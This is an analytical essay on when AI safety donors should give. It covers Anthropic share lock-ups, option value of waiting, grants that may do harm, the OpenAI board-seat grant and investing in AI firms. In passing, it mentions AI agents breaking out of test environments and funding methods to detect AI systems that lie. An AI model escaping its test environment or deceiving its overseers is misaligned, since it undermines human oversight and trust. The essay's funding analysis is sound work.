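Most of the shares can't be transferred yet because of Anthropic's lock-up, an agreement not to sell shares for a fixed period after a listing. Employees other than the founders may sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, and more in stages over the following months. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, the founders may transfer up to 29% of their shares after 180 days, or soon after the company's first-quarter results if those come sooner, which means mid-May 2027 at the latest. They must keep the rest until the third-quarter results or mid-November 2027, whichever is earlier. At the offering price, the 29% is worth about $41 billion.

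Anthropic employees donated shares in August, and the company matched them in October with 28 million shares worth $2 billion, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. But shares given to a donor-advised fund don't fund any work until the donor recommends a grant.

The OpenAI Foundation is making grants faster than it did last year, when it gave very little. Of the roughly $41 million it granted in 2025, $40.5 million went to 208 American community nonprofits, according to Sina Finance's *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (2026). The $1 billion it has approved this year is still only about 0.6% of its assets.

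### The case for giving first

In December 2025, one donor who usually gives away half of their income was considering dipping into savings to give more. The donor imagined that others would give a favourite charity $1 million that year and $10 million the next. Suppose the donor has $200,000 and can either give it all in the first year or split it evenly between the two. The second $100,000 would raise the charity's budget by 9% in the first year but only 1% in the next. The donor also regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, before Open Philanthropy started funding it.

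Early money can also influence what later donors support. New funders will probably start by choosing among existing organisations, so paying for a group's first year can make it one of their options. Current funders are slow to provide this early money, and good projects often wait three to six months for a decision. A government may also settle its position on AI before the founders can sell their shares.

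Early donors can easily overstate the benefit of influencing later donors, because they should count only the improvement in how later donors spend their money. Suppose a $500,000 grant raises a new group's chance of attracting $10 million later by 20 percentage points. The grant then moves an expected $2 million to the group. If the later donor would otherwise have given the money to a group 80% as good, the early grant has added only 20% of that $2 million, or $400,000.

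Manifund applies the argument to a much larger donor. A billion dollars given this year might be half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits and the money grows tenfold, so will the fortunes of other donors who hold AI shares. The $100 billion a year that those donors were waiting to give will have become $1 trillion a year, and the first donor's $10 billion will equal only 1% of that. Manifund concludes that large donors should give 30–50% of their current budgets before the end of 2029, whereas a draft by MacAskill suggested 5%. To give 30–50% at a steady rate over three years, a donor would grant about 11% to 21% of the remaining money each year.

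### Testing the share argument

The tenfold growth makes no difference to Manifund's result, because $10 billion out of $1 trillion is 1%, the same share as $1 billion out of $100 billion. The fall from 50% to 1% comes entirely from the assumption that other donors' giving would rise a hundredfold even if share prices stayed the same.

That assumption seems to compare funding for AI safety with giving to all causes. A year in which $1 billion is half of all funding roughly describes AI safety today. But $100 billion a year is Ransohoff's high case for giving to every cause.

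The answer can change if both figures cover only AI safety. A donor who added $1 billion to this year's $1.6 billion would provide 38% of the total. If the donor waited until 2029, others would be giving $6.6 billion by then if the current trend continued.

- If the money tripled, the donor's share would be 31%, a little less than now.
- If it grew tenfold and others stayed on trend, the share would be 60%.
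- If it grew tenfold and others' giving rose tenfold above the trend, the share would be 13%.

The last case is more realistic than the one before it for a donor who holds the same shares as everyone else. But it also assumes that the other donors would spend their gains as soon as they made them.

A donor's share of funding may also be a poor measure of impact. For a small donor, using it amounts to assuming that η is 1 and that k stays the same. If k does stay the same, holding is better only when G × s, the usable money that each held dollar becomes, exceeds the figure in this table.

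| Rise in total giving | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 100-fold | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

A funder that expects to triple its money and sees a 60% chance of being able to use it has a figure of 1.8 (3 × 0.6), so it should grant now in every case. A funder certain of a tenfold gain should hold if giving rises fourfold and η is 1 or less.

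But k could also rise. If the field had ten times as many capable teams, it could absorb ten times as much money with no loss of value. Early grants that train people and start organisations would help raise k, so when some donors give early, others lose less by waiting.

### Whether new donors will fund the same things

Someone choosing a grant should include in S only money for similar work. The OpenAI Foundation's first two priorities are curing diseases and AI resilience, its term for technical ways to reduce AI's risks and increase its benefits. In May it set aside $250 million to study how AI affects jobs and the economy, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026). The first commitment from Anthropic's fund was $200 million for research on AI's effects on workers. Neither organisation had published detailed plans for its money by October.

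Employees' own gifts are more likely to go to AI safety. TechCrunch's interviews, as reported by UA.News, suggest much of the money will go to safety research and groups associated with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most cost-effective ways to do good. Technical research may therefore quickly become crowded with donors. People who want to slow AI development expect little help from donors who made their money at an AI company.

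Political work may stay short of money for legal reasons. Anthropic's fund can't pay for lobbying, the OpenAI Foundation can't make political donations, and private foundations face tight limits on supporting lobbying. American groups organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code can lobby without limit, but donors can't deduct their gifts to them. A donor can give a federal candidate at most $7,000 directly for the primary and general election combined, so a campaign can benefit more from a thousand ordinary donors than from one billionaire.

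Suppose funding for technical research is about to rise tenfold while funding for lobbying rises by half. With η at 1, a dollar given to research after the rise will do 10% as much good as one given today, and a dollar given to lobbying will do 67% as much. A donor who supports both should give the research money first, unless the lobbying has an early deadline. Donors can infer very little about either figure from the prospect of $435 billion in philanthropy.

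### Whether they will spend promptly

Fortune (2026) reports that American donor-advised funds hold over $300 billion and pay out about a quarter of it each year. Berger's figure in the Asterisk discussion was around 20%. Either rate would be high enough to support Ransohoff's assumption of 10%. But Reich pointed out that the industry doesn't publish payouts for individual funds. If one account pays out 40% a year and another of the same size pays nothing, the average is 20%, even though half the money is idle. Busy employees in their twenties and thirties might easily hold idle accounts.

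When large donors are slow to spend, others have less reason to give this year instead of next. If AI safety giving stays near $2 billion in 2027, a dollar will do nearly as much good then as it does now, so a donor who needs six months to investigate a grant loses little by taking them. The funding shortage also lasts longer, which gives donors more time to make unusually valuable grants before the large donors begin spending.

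Large funders could themselves remove much of the difference in how much a donation achieves from year to year. If Coefficient Giving expects a lot of new money in 2028, it can spend more of its own in 2027 and leave later projects to the new donors. It seems to be doing this, since it expects to give about three times as much to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026 as in 2025. The better it anticipates the new money, the less a small donor gains from giving early. It probably can't anticipate it perfectly, because it is short of staff and there are things it can't fund.

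### When promised money doesn't come

The FTX Future Fund started in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and by September it had committed about $160 million. FTX went bankrupt in November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its commitments. Some grantees also had to give money back. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, agreed to return about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX that year.

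The damage went beyond the lost grants. People had left their jobs to start AI safety projects because money seemed plentiful. When it disappeared, more projects were competing for roughly the same amount of funding as before, so a project had to be better to get funded.

Unlike FTX, Anthropic has publicly traded shares, publishes accounts, and held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. But The Tech Portal also reports that it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, so it would be in trouble if revenue stopped growing. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding. Even without fraud or bankruptcy, a 70% fall in the share price would remove most of the expected money.

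Holding some money is more attractive when other donors' new money might not arrive. Suppose other donors give $10 million this year. Next year there is an 80% chance that they give $100 million and a 20% chance that they give $10 million again. With η at 1, a dollar next year does a tenth as much good as a dollar today in the first case and the same amount in the second. On average, it does 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28 times as much good as a dollar today. A donor who assumed that the $100 million was certain would estimate 0.1.

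Giving now is still better in this example unless the held money grows more than 3.6-fold. Most of the value of holding comes from the case in which Anthropic fails, so a reserve kept for that case shouldn't be in Anthropic shares, and probably not in any AI shares. A donor who helps start an organisation should also pay for at least its first two years, or tell the founders plainly that nobody has promised the next grant.

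### Small donors and the largest

A donor with $100,000 can treat everyone else's spending as fixed. They should ask whether the specific work they support will have more money in two years, and give early if it will. They can also look for projects that large funders have to turn down. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar it grants to AI safety on behalf of Moskovitz and Tuna.

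An Anthropic employee whose shares are still under lock-up has less choice. One option is a swap, in which another donor gives to AI safety now and the employee later gives the same amount to that donor's preferred cause. The other donor takes the risk that the shares collapse or the employee changes their mind. Borrowing against the shares would also let the employee give sooner, but the employee would then bear the risk of a collapse.

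The largest funders can't treat the total as fixed. If Coefficient Giving doubled its $1.2 billion, AI safety funding would rise from $1.6 billion to $2.8 billion, and with η at 1 the last dollar would do only 57% as much good as the next dollar does today. A funder that provided all of the money would have a 100% share every year however it timed its spending, so it couldn't use the share argument to decide when to spend. Manifund's billion-dollar donor falls between a small donor and a sole funder, because its gift doubles the field's funding and halves the value of a further dollar.

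A large funder should therefore choose a path for the field's total spending, then subtract what others are likely to give. Suppose the field's donors have $20 billion between them and the best spending rate for the field is 10% a year, or $2 billion. If the others can give only $400 million this year because their shares are under lock-up, the large funder should give $1.6 billion, provided it can find enough grants above its bar. If they give $1.2 billion next year, it should cut its giving to about $800 million.

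This works only if the money the funder subtracts will reach grantees. A funder that cuts its budget because Anthropic's founders have pledged $112 billion could leave good projects without support until late 2027 or later. It would do better to ask grantees each quarter what other donors have paid them and reduce its own grants only once the new money has arrived.

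## When waiting for information beats acting

A funder that knows how much to grant this year may still not know whether a particular grant will do good or harm. If it expects to know more next year, it may do better to postpone the grant, even though a later grant usually achieves less.

Suppose a group wants money to campaign for a law that would make AI companies get a licence before they train their most capable systems. The funder sees a 60% chance that the law would make AI safer, in which case the grant is worth 10 units of good. It sees a 40% chance that the law would backfire, perhaps by pushing development somewhere more careless, in which case the grant does 8 units of harm. Zero stands for what the money would do at the fund's bar. On average, the grant is worth

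0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8

A funder that had to decide today should make the grant. But suppose it can wait a year and will then know for certain whether the law would help. The delay reduces the benefit in the good case by a quarter, to 7.5, because the campaign starts later and some governments will already have chosen another approach. In the bad case, the funder keeps its money. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 7.5 = 4.5, so the funder should wait.

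### Quasi-option value

Economists first worked out this result for land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher asked when it makes sense to develop a natural area, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. An owner can clear a forest next year instead of this year, but can't bring an old forest back. Clearing it now gives up the chance to learn what it is worth and then choose. Quasi-option value is the extra value of keeping such a choice open when information is coming and one of the options can't be undone.

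The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates this with an owner who waits to find out how valuable a forest is. If it proves valuable, the owner keeps it and gets 320. If it doesn't, the owner clears it and gets 140, whereas keeping it would have brought 60. Waiting is worthwhile because the owner makes a different choice in each case.

The advantage of waiting doesn't depend on disliking risk, as *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) points out. The funder in the licensing example cares only about the average outcome and still does better by waiting.

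Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought the idea to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A firm is deciding whether to build a factory, and next year it will know whether the product's price has risen or fallen. If it builds now, it loses the chance to see the price first, and Dixit and Pindyck count that loss as part of the factory's cost. In *The options approach to capital investment*, they criticise the rule that most business schools teach, which treats each investment as a choice between now and never.

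A funder can compare the loss from delay with the value of the information. If the funder waited a year and learned nothing, the grant would be worth 0.6 × 7.5 − 0.4 × 8 = 1.3, which is 1.5 less than the 2.8 it is worth now. The information raises the value from 1.3 to 4.5, so it is worth 3.2. Ben Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* gives the rule that a firm should invest now only if the loss from deferring exceeds the value of the information. Here the information is worth about twice the loss from delay.

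Economists have used similar names for different numbers. Fisher concluded that Arrow and Fisher's option value and Dixit and Pindyck's were the same. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found a flaw in a later version of his proof. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains the difference. In the licensing example, Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value is 3.2, the value of the news to a funder that has already decided to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is 1.7, the amount by which waiting beats granting now. The OECD uses "quasi-option value" for the 1.7.

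Mixing them up can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the news will be right only 85% of the time. The quasi-option value falls to about 2.0, but a funder that waits also keeps the 1.3 that the grant would be worth next year without any news. Waiting is therefore worth about 3.3 in total, more than the 2.8 from granting now. A funder that compared only the quasi-option value with the 2.8 might wrongly grant now. Traeger's rule is to act now only if the grant is worth more than the two values combined.

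There is little evidence on how large these values are. OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered much less than basic questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. It also describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. The cost of committing immediately, instead of learning more for another year, was over 75% of the average amount they would pay. The survey was small and asked about hypothetical payments. The Costa Rican result is more useful to a funder, because an error in the 60% or the 8 can easily matter more than a careful calculation of the value of waiting.

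### When waiting wins

Waiting is better than acting in the licensing example because the funder can't undo the grant, and news that could change the funder's decision will come before the opportunity closes, even if the funder grants nothing.

The funder can usually undo some of a grant's effects. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far the effects would fade once funding stopped and how far the funder could reverse them. The money can almost never be recovered, but a fellowship's influence may fade within a few years, while a law may last for decades. If the funder could limit the harm to 3 by withdrawing support at the first sign of trouble, granting now would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 3 = 4.8, which is more than the 4.5 from waiting. Waiting is better only if the remaining harm exceeds 3.75.

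The news also has to be reliable enough to change the decision. The table assumes that the news is equally reliable whether the law would help or backfire. The middle columns show the funder's estimate, after the news, of the chance that the law would help. Before the news, that estimate is 60%.

| How often the news is right | Estimate after good news | Estimate after bad news | Value of waiting | Better choice |
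|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 65% | 55% | 1.3 | Grant now |
| 75% | 82% | 33% | 2.6 | Grant now |
| 78% | 84% | 30% | 2.8 | About equal |
| 90% | 93% | 14% | 3.7 | Wait |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 4.5 | Wait |

News that is right less than about 58% of the time has no value, because the funder would make the grant next year whatever the news was. News that is right between 58% and 78% of the time would improve the decision, but not by enough to make up for the delay, so waiting would be a mistake even though the funder would know more next year.

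The opportunity also has to last. Waiting is worse than acting if it destroys more than 53% of the benefit in the good case, even if the news is perfect. It is also worse if the opportunity has more than a 38% chance of disappearing within the year. Under the equal blend of three AI forecasts, the forecast event had a 17% chance of happening within a year. If that event ended the opportunity, waiting would be worth 83% of 4.5, or 3.7, and would still be better than acting. Under the shortest of those forecasts, the chance was 37%, which would make the two choices almost equal.

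Postponing a proposal also takes staff time, because someone has to read it again next year, when better ones may have arrived. In the example, waiting is better by only 1.7 units, so the funder should decide now if a second review would displace another grant worth more than that. This is a real concern for an organisation as short of staff as Coefficient Giving. It matters most when the funder expects important proposals next year and doesn't expect to learn much about the old one.

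### What only a grant can teach

A funder will learn some things whether or not it makes grants, such as which models laboratories release, who wins elections, and whether courts uphold a law. But it can learn whether a new team works well together, or whether the team's method for catching deceptive AI systems succeeds, only if someone funds the team.

If the funder in the example can learn only by granting, waiting a year is worth 1.3, while granting everything now is worth 2.8. The funder could also grant only some of the money now. Arrow and Fisher's case for delay applies to all-or-nothing decisions, and later economists found that it often fails when people can choose how much to invest.

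The funder could grant a tenth of the money now as a pilot and decide on the rest in a year. Suppose the pilot does a tenth of the good or harm of the full grant and also reveals whether the law would help. If the law would help, the funder gets 1 from the pilot and 90% of 7.5 from the rest, for a total of 7.75. If it would do harm, the funder loses 0.8 and stops. The average is 4.3.

| Choice | News arrives anyway | Only a grant produces the news |
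|---|---|---|
| Grant everything now | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| Grant a tenth now, decide on the rest in a year | 4.3 | 4.3 |

The pilot is nearly as good as waiting if the news would arrive anyway, and far better if it wouldn't. A funder should choose the pilot unless it is at least 95% confident that the news will arrive without the pilot.

A pilot needs to be as informative as any other source of news. If its results take a year, they must be right at least 78% of the time for the pilot to beat a full grant now. If they take six months, and the payoff in the good case has fallen by only an eighth, the break-even accuracy drops to 71%.

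Some pilots can do as much harm as the full grant. A group might need only a tenth of the money to get a bad bill introduced, and opponents might use the bill to discredit all regulation of AI. If the pilot did the full 8 units of harm in the bad case, it would be worth about 1.5, and the funder would do better to make the whole grant or wait for news from elsewhere.

The larger problem for AI governance is that pilots often test the wrong thing. The funder is unsure whether licensing makes AI safer, but a year of campaigning would mostly show whether the group can win over legislators and draft a workable bill. As evidence about safety, the result might be right only 55% of the time, which is too low to have any value. Technical research is often easier to test. If a group claims that it can detect when an AI system is lying, another team can give the group systems that sometimes lie and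 count its mistakes.

When a pilot can't answer the question, the funder can pay someone to study it. For licensing, a researcher might look at what happened when governments licensed other dangerous technologies, or interview companies about where they would move. Suppose a study gives a reliable answer in three months, by which time the value of the good case has fallen only to about 9.4. The grant would then be worth 5.6 on average before subtracting the cost of the study, compared with 4.5 if the funder waits a year for the same answer. An impatient funder therefore has a stronger reason to pay for information than a patient one.

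Grants can also create later choices. Dixit and Pindyck make this point about research and development, where a company that counts only the direct returns will invest too little. An AI safety funder faces the same problem with new organisations. If the licensing group would disband without money this year, there would be nobody to fund next year, so waiting would be worth nothing however good the news was. A small grant now would keep the group together and let the funder decide next year whether to give more.

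Waiting for results helps only if somebody checks them. Before it pays for a pilot, the funder should write down which results would lead it to make the full grant, which would lead it to stop, and who will judge. A grantee's own report is poor evidence if the grantee would call its year a success either way. An outside expert who reviews several grantees' work without knowing which ones the funder favours costs more, but can provide information that changes a decision.

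Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, before the evidence was clear. The field was small and, as Tuna told Stanford PACS, most people thought the risks were speculative. She didn't fully share her colleagues' sense of urgency until she had watched several more years of AI progress. By then, the organisation had grantmakers who knew the field, probably far more than if it had waited until everyone was convinced.

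### How much a year has taught

A funder can use the table of news quality to test its own expectations. For a year of waiting to pay off in the licensing example, the news must move the funder's estimate from 60% to at least 84% or to 30% or less. If the funder wrote down its estimates a year or two ago, it can check how often they have since moved that far.

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive have moved a lot in two years, both later and earlier. At the end of 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2031. That date moved to 2033 by early 2026, then to October 2032 by July. When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. That November he said "around 2030", because progress had been slower than in the scenario. A year later, the group gave AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks a 35–65% chance of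 arriving before 2028.

A funder that followed these forecasts would have changed its plans twice. With η at 1 and a 2% yearly hazard from other causes, the best spending rate would have been about 24% in April 2025, 17% that November, and 48% at the end of 2026. Part of the last increase may come from the change of definition from AGI to the AI Futures Project's term. Even so, a funder that cut its grants in late 2025 because it seemed to have more time would have regretted it within a year.

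Careful forecasters can change direction like this. If these forecasters had expected to adopt later dates, they should have done so immediately, so nobody can know in advance which way next year's news will move a good forecast. How much a funder gains from waiting depends on how much uncertainty is left afterwards, and a range of 35–65% for a date about a year away still leaves a great deal.

News about AI timelines also matters more for some grants than for others. It could change a decision about doctoral scholarships, which are nearly useless if powerful AI arrives in 2027. It matters much less for the licensing grant, because the law could help or backfire whether AGI comes in 2028 or 2033. A funder that says it is waiting for "more clarity on timelines" should be able to name a grant it would make under one date and turn down under another.

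Researchers have been slower to work out which goals are worth pursuing. Muehlhauser warned in 2021 that several people, including himself, had spent years on research meant to provide strategic clarity, and that it wasn't clear they had much more of it than a few years earlier. He thought some recent work had helped a little. The studies he found most informative included forecasts of AI progress and an analysis of which countries and companies supply the equipment for making advanced chips. But the answers depended on many factors, and researchers had examined only a few in depth.

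He also found clarity harder to reach in AI governance than in work on pandemics, another of Open Philanthropy's causes. That suggests funders should estimate the speed of learning separately for each field. If five years of research raised a funder's confidence in licensing from 55% to 60%, the funder has little reason to expect another year to raise it to 84%.

Muehlhauser was judging the work of a small field, and funders may learn more from events than from research. He listed "just seeing how things play out in the world" as another source of clarity. Since 2021, governments have passed AI laws, companies have adopted safety policies and then weakened some of them, and researchers have seen AI agents break out of test environments. A funder can now judge some ideas by what happened when people tried them. But other funders' grants paid for much of that experience, so funders can't all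 wait for it.

Deliberate investigation can also produce information much faster than waiting does. The AI Futures Project moved its dates in late 2026 mainly because of METR's 11-week study of Anthropic. METR could learn this much because it had access to the company and its staff knew what to look for. A funder that had spent those 11 weeks reading the news would have learned much less.

Waiting until experts agree may also be a mistake. Funders need some account of how a grant leads to a good outcome, but they can act on different accounts as long as they don't undo each other's work. One can support licensing while another supports open research on safety, even if each thinks the other's goal is less important. Waiting for consensus makes more sense when one group's project could ruin another's, as when a failed bill makes the next one harder to pass.

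### Leaving questions to later AI

Some AI strategy researchers argued in 2026 that people should leave many questions for later, because AI will soon make them much easier to answer. They expect the world to become able to do 100 times as much strategic research as it can today, and they roughly guess that this is five years away, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. A paper written now may add almost nothing if nobody needs its answer before then.

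They would therefore postpone questions such as how to divide distant galaxies or what legal system would suit superintelligent agents. They would keep working on questions that people must answer sooner, such as which dangers could arise before superintelligence, which political checks and balances AI might weaken first, and which early decisions will be hard to reverse. Even for a question that can wait, they recommend a small first attempt in case they are wrong about the timing.

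For a funder, this is a claim that excellent information will arrive by itself, so whether to wait depends on how long the funder can delay the grant. If the good case in the licensing example loses a quarter of its remaining value every year, it will be worth 2.4 after five years, and waiting that long for a perfect answer will be worth 1.4, half the value of granting now. If the answer came after a year and a half, waiting would be worth 3.9. Waiting for certainty beats granting now only if the answer arrives within about 2.6 years.

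One reader objected that help from AI might not come in time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will do 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that it will add nothing. Research on the question today is then worth about half as much as it would be if no help were coming. That is a significant reduction, but the best project on a question that might be able to wait could easily be more than twice as good as the best project on an urgent one. At a 90% chance of help, today's research is worth about a tenth as much.

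The reader doubted that the chance of later help was often above 90%. People outside the leading companies might not get access to the best systems, or AI might become very good at engineering while still poor at philosophy. The answer might also be needed early, because persuading people of a new idea takes time. If each doubling of the work on a question adds the same amount of value, the reader's figures would mean doing half as much work on questions with a 50% chance of later help, and a tenth as much on those with a 90% chance.

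One of the researchers accepted the arithmetic but thought a chance above 90% was realistic for many questions, since a technological singularity would bring enormous progress on almost everything. He also argued that a simple discount might be misleading, because early work matters mainly in the worlds where the help doesn't come, and those worlds could be easier or harder to influence than the others. It might be even more useful to make the help more likely, for example by building AI tools that are good at strategic analysis.

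Both sides were discussing research that people can do by thinking. Other preparations need equipment, staff or political support, and a clever analysis in 2031 can't provide those retroactively. Another reader gave the example of systems that detect and defend against new diseases. A funder could reasonably leave a design question about such a system to later AI while paying now for laboratories, sensors and people who know how to run them.

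### When waiting becomes a habit

A funder that waits for news and doesn't get it faces the same choice a year later, when the grant is worth less. In the licensing example, granting after one year without news is worth 1.3. Waiting is worth 3.4 if news is certain to arrive in the second year, so waiting still looks better. After two years, granting is worth 0.2 and waiting another year is worth 2.5. After three years, the grant isn't worth making without news. A funder that always expects the answer next year will therefore never make the grant if no news comes, even though granting was worth 2.8 at the start.

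Waiting becomes easier to justify as time passes. At first, the funder should wait only if the news has at least a 47% chance of arriving within the year. After a year without news, the required chance falls to 35%, because the delay has already damaged the grant so much that the funder has less to lose by waiting again. To avoid repeatedly extending the wait, the funder should decide at the start what news it is waiting for and when it will act without that news. It should also treat a year without news as evidence that the next year may bring none either.

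Coefficient Giving waited too long on lead poisoning. It started slowly, partly to wait for more data, but has since expanded its work, in part through the Lead Exposure Action Fund, which it launched with other donors in 2024.

The usual argument for waiting was weak in this case. Scientists already knew that lead was harmful, so more data could mainly improve estimates of how many children it affected, where the lead came from, and which projects would remove it most cheaply. A grant for testing paint or spices might have achieved little, but it was unlikely to do serious harm. If the bad case in the licensing example were a loss of 1 instead of 8, granting now would be worth 5.6 and waiting only 4.5. Delaying work on lead did irreversible damage to the children exposed in the meantime.

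The OECD describes a similar problem in climate policy. A government that postpones action may avoid spending money on something it can't reverse, but warming continues while it waits, and that may be irreversible too. A funder should therefore ask which consequences of acting or waiting it couldn't undo.

One regretted delay doesn't show how often funders should wait. Tuna is judging the delay on lead in hindsight, and interviews rarely cover the grants that an organisation was right to postpone. But many AI safety grants are more like lead than like the licensing campaign. If stipends for new researchers or computing power for a team that tests AI systems don't help, the main loss is the money. For grants like these, the hope of knowing more next year is usually not a good enough reason to wait.

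## Grants that may do harm

A grant to campaign for a law or to fund a company that builds AI could leave the world worse off than no grant. Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether a grant does good or harm on balance. Muehlhauser gives two examples in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020). Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics more cooperative through economic growth, or might leave too little time to make AI safe.

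Muehlhauser illustrates the effect with a $1 million grant that has a 40% chance of doing 100 units of good and otherwise does nothing, for an average of 40 units of good. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average falls to 20, even though success is twice as likely as harm. A funder who requires an average of at least 30 units per million dollars should make the safe grant and reject the risky one. To average 40 units, the risky grant would need a 60% chance of success, or a benefit of 150 units if it succeeded.

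Open Philanthropy practised "hits-based giving", in which a few large successes make up for many failures. This works much better when the failures achieve nothing than when they do harm. Muehlhauser had encountered sign uncertainty (uncertainty about whether a grant would do more good than harm) more often in AI governance than in technical research, though it affected some technical grants too.

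### The OpenAI grant

The most disputed grant in AI safety went to OpenAI, which now leads the race to build AI. In 2017, OpenAI was a nonprofit little more than a year old, and it worked mostly on advancing AI. It asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a broader grant of $30 million over three years for OpenAI's general work, along with a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky, who would help oversee safety and governance.

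Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, not the money. It thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that only worked on reducing risk if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. Karnofsky could encourage safety research from the inside, and Open Philanthropy would learn how a leading AI lab worked. Safety research might also become more respectable if a leading lab took it seriously.

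Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI was mainly getting approval from Open Philanthropy's grant. Hoffman reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's support for OpenAI's claim to be a safety project. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

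Others think OpenAI has done harm by speeding up AI and drawing attention to it. Karnofsky acknowledges this criticism and agrees that, other things being equal, faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare.

A defender of the grant, in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, says it is a mistake to think OpenAI might not have existed without Open Philanthropy. On this account, Sam Altman offered the seat as a friendly invitation and wouldn't have minded a refusal. Karnofsky then pressed the other leaders to spend time on safety, though it is hard to prove what any one board member changed.

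This answers the claim that the grant created OpenAI, but not Hoffman's point about approval. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was also a substantial sum, almost a quarter of the roughly $130 million in donations that OpenAI later said its nonprofit had received. But Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, so the grant probably didn't matter much to OpenAI's finances after that.

The benefit of the board seat is just as uncertain. In November 2023, after Karnofsky had left, the board dismissed Altman, but he returned within five days because most of the staff threatened to leave. Directors evidently had less control than their legal powers suggested. The harm and the benefit are both too unclear to show whether the grant was a mistake.

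### Investing in AI to pay for safety

A reserve invested in AI companies can also speed up AI before the funder grants any of it. Jaan Tallinn, who pays for AI safety work with the proceeds of his AI investments, joined Moskovitz in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Critics often ask him why he invests in a technology that worries him.

Tallinn replies that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. He thinks that if he had declined to invest, Anthropic would have raised as much from venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms. His giving also depends on his wealth, so he would have had less to spend on safety.

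Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought increased the risk of catastrophe. He also worried that investing would bias him in the company's favour.

Tallinn accepts that the criticism is fair if investors judge a policy by what would happen if everyone like them followed it. One investor's refusal might have changed nothing, but Anthropic might have found it harder to recruit its first staff if every investor known for caring about safety had refused. Tallinn finds it plausible but unclear that such investors helped Anthropic recruit. One critic suggested that he publish his concerns about a company before investing, so that engineers could weigh them before joining.

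In 2023, Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* reported that Tallinn thought he had failed. He later wrote that a world without his investment in Anthropic didn't seem obviously better. Both views can be true, since a strategy can fail to make AI safe without making it more dangerous.

Suppose that for every dollar a donor invests in an AI company, other investors would otherwise have supplied 90 cents, so the company ends up with only 10 cents more. If the dollar grows tenfold, the donor can grant $10 later instead of $1 now, a gain of $9. If money does as much good later as it does today, investing is worse than granting now only if an extra dollar for the company does more than 90 times as much harm as a dollar of safety funding does good. But if a later dollar does only a tenth as much good, the donor gains nothing by waiting, and any harm at all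 makes investing the worse choice.

The result therefore depends as much on what money will buy later as on whether other investors would have stepped in. Tallinn also concedes that his policy works badly if AI arrives very soon, because much of his wealth is hard to sell. The company will by then have spent his money on building AI, and he may never get to fund the safety work.

The charge of doing harm is weaker for a reserve of listed shares. A funder who buys shares in Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, on the stock exchange usually pays another investor, not the company. The purchase might raise the share price slightly, which would make it cheaper for Alphabet to raise money and pay staff in shares. Buying new shares in a funding round does more harm because it pays for researchers and computers directly. Funders who want AI shares for their growth should therefore buy them from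 other investors where they can.

### Campaigns, weak projects and lasting laws

Advocacy can turn a shared concern into a party issue. In the late 1990s, Gallup polls found that about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans. Some people blame campaigners for letting Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president, become the face of the issue. Others blame fossil fuel companies that paid to spread doubt. If the companies were mainly responsible, more careful campaigning wouldn't have helped much.

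AI hadn't divided the parties in this way by July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a plan to block state AI laws. But AI companies now put money into politics. Anthropic donated to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and argued that governments should be able to verify companies' safety claims. Opponents can portray such a donation as an attempt to buy favorable rules, even if the company's motives are good.

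Some people in the field would fund only campaigns with specific, achievable demands. They worry that a vague campaign to slow AI down would provoke opposition and make better campaigns harder later. Others reply that AI is developing too fast to wait for better campaigns. A funder can reduce the risk by checking whether politicians from both parties support a bill before paying for a public campaign.

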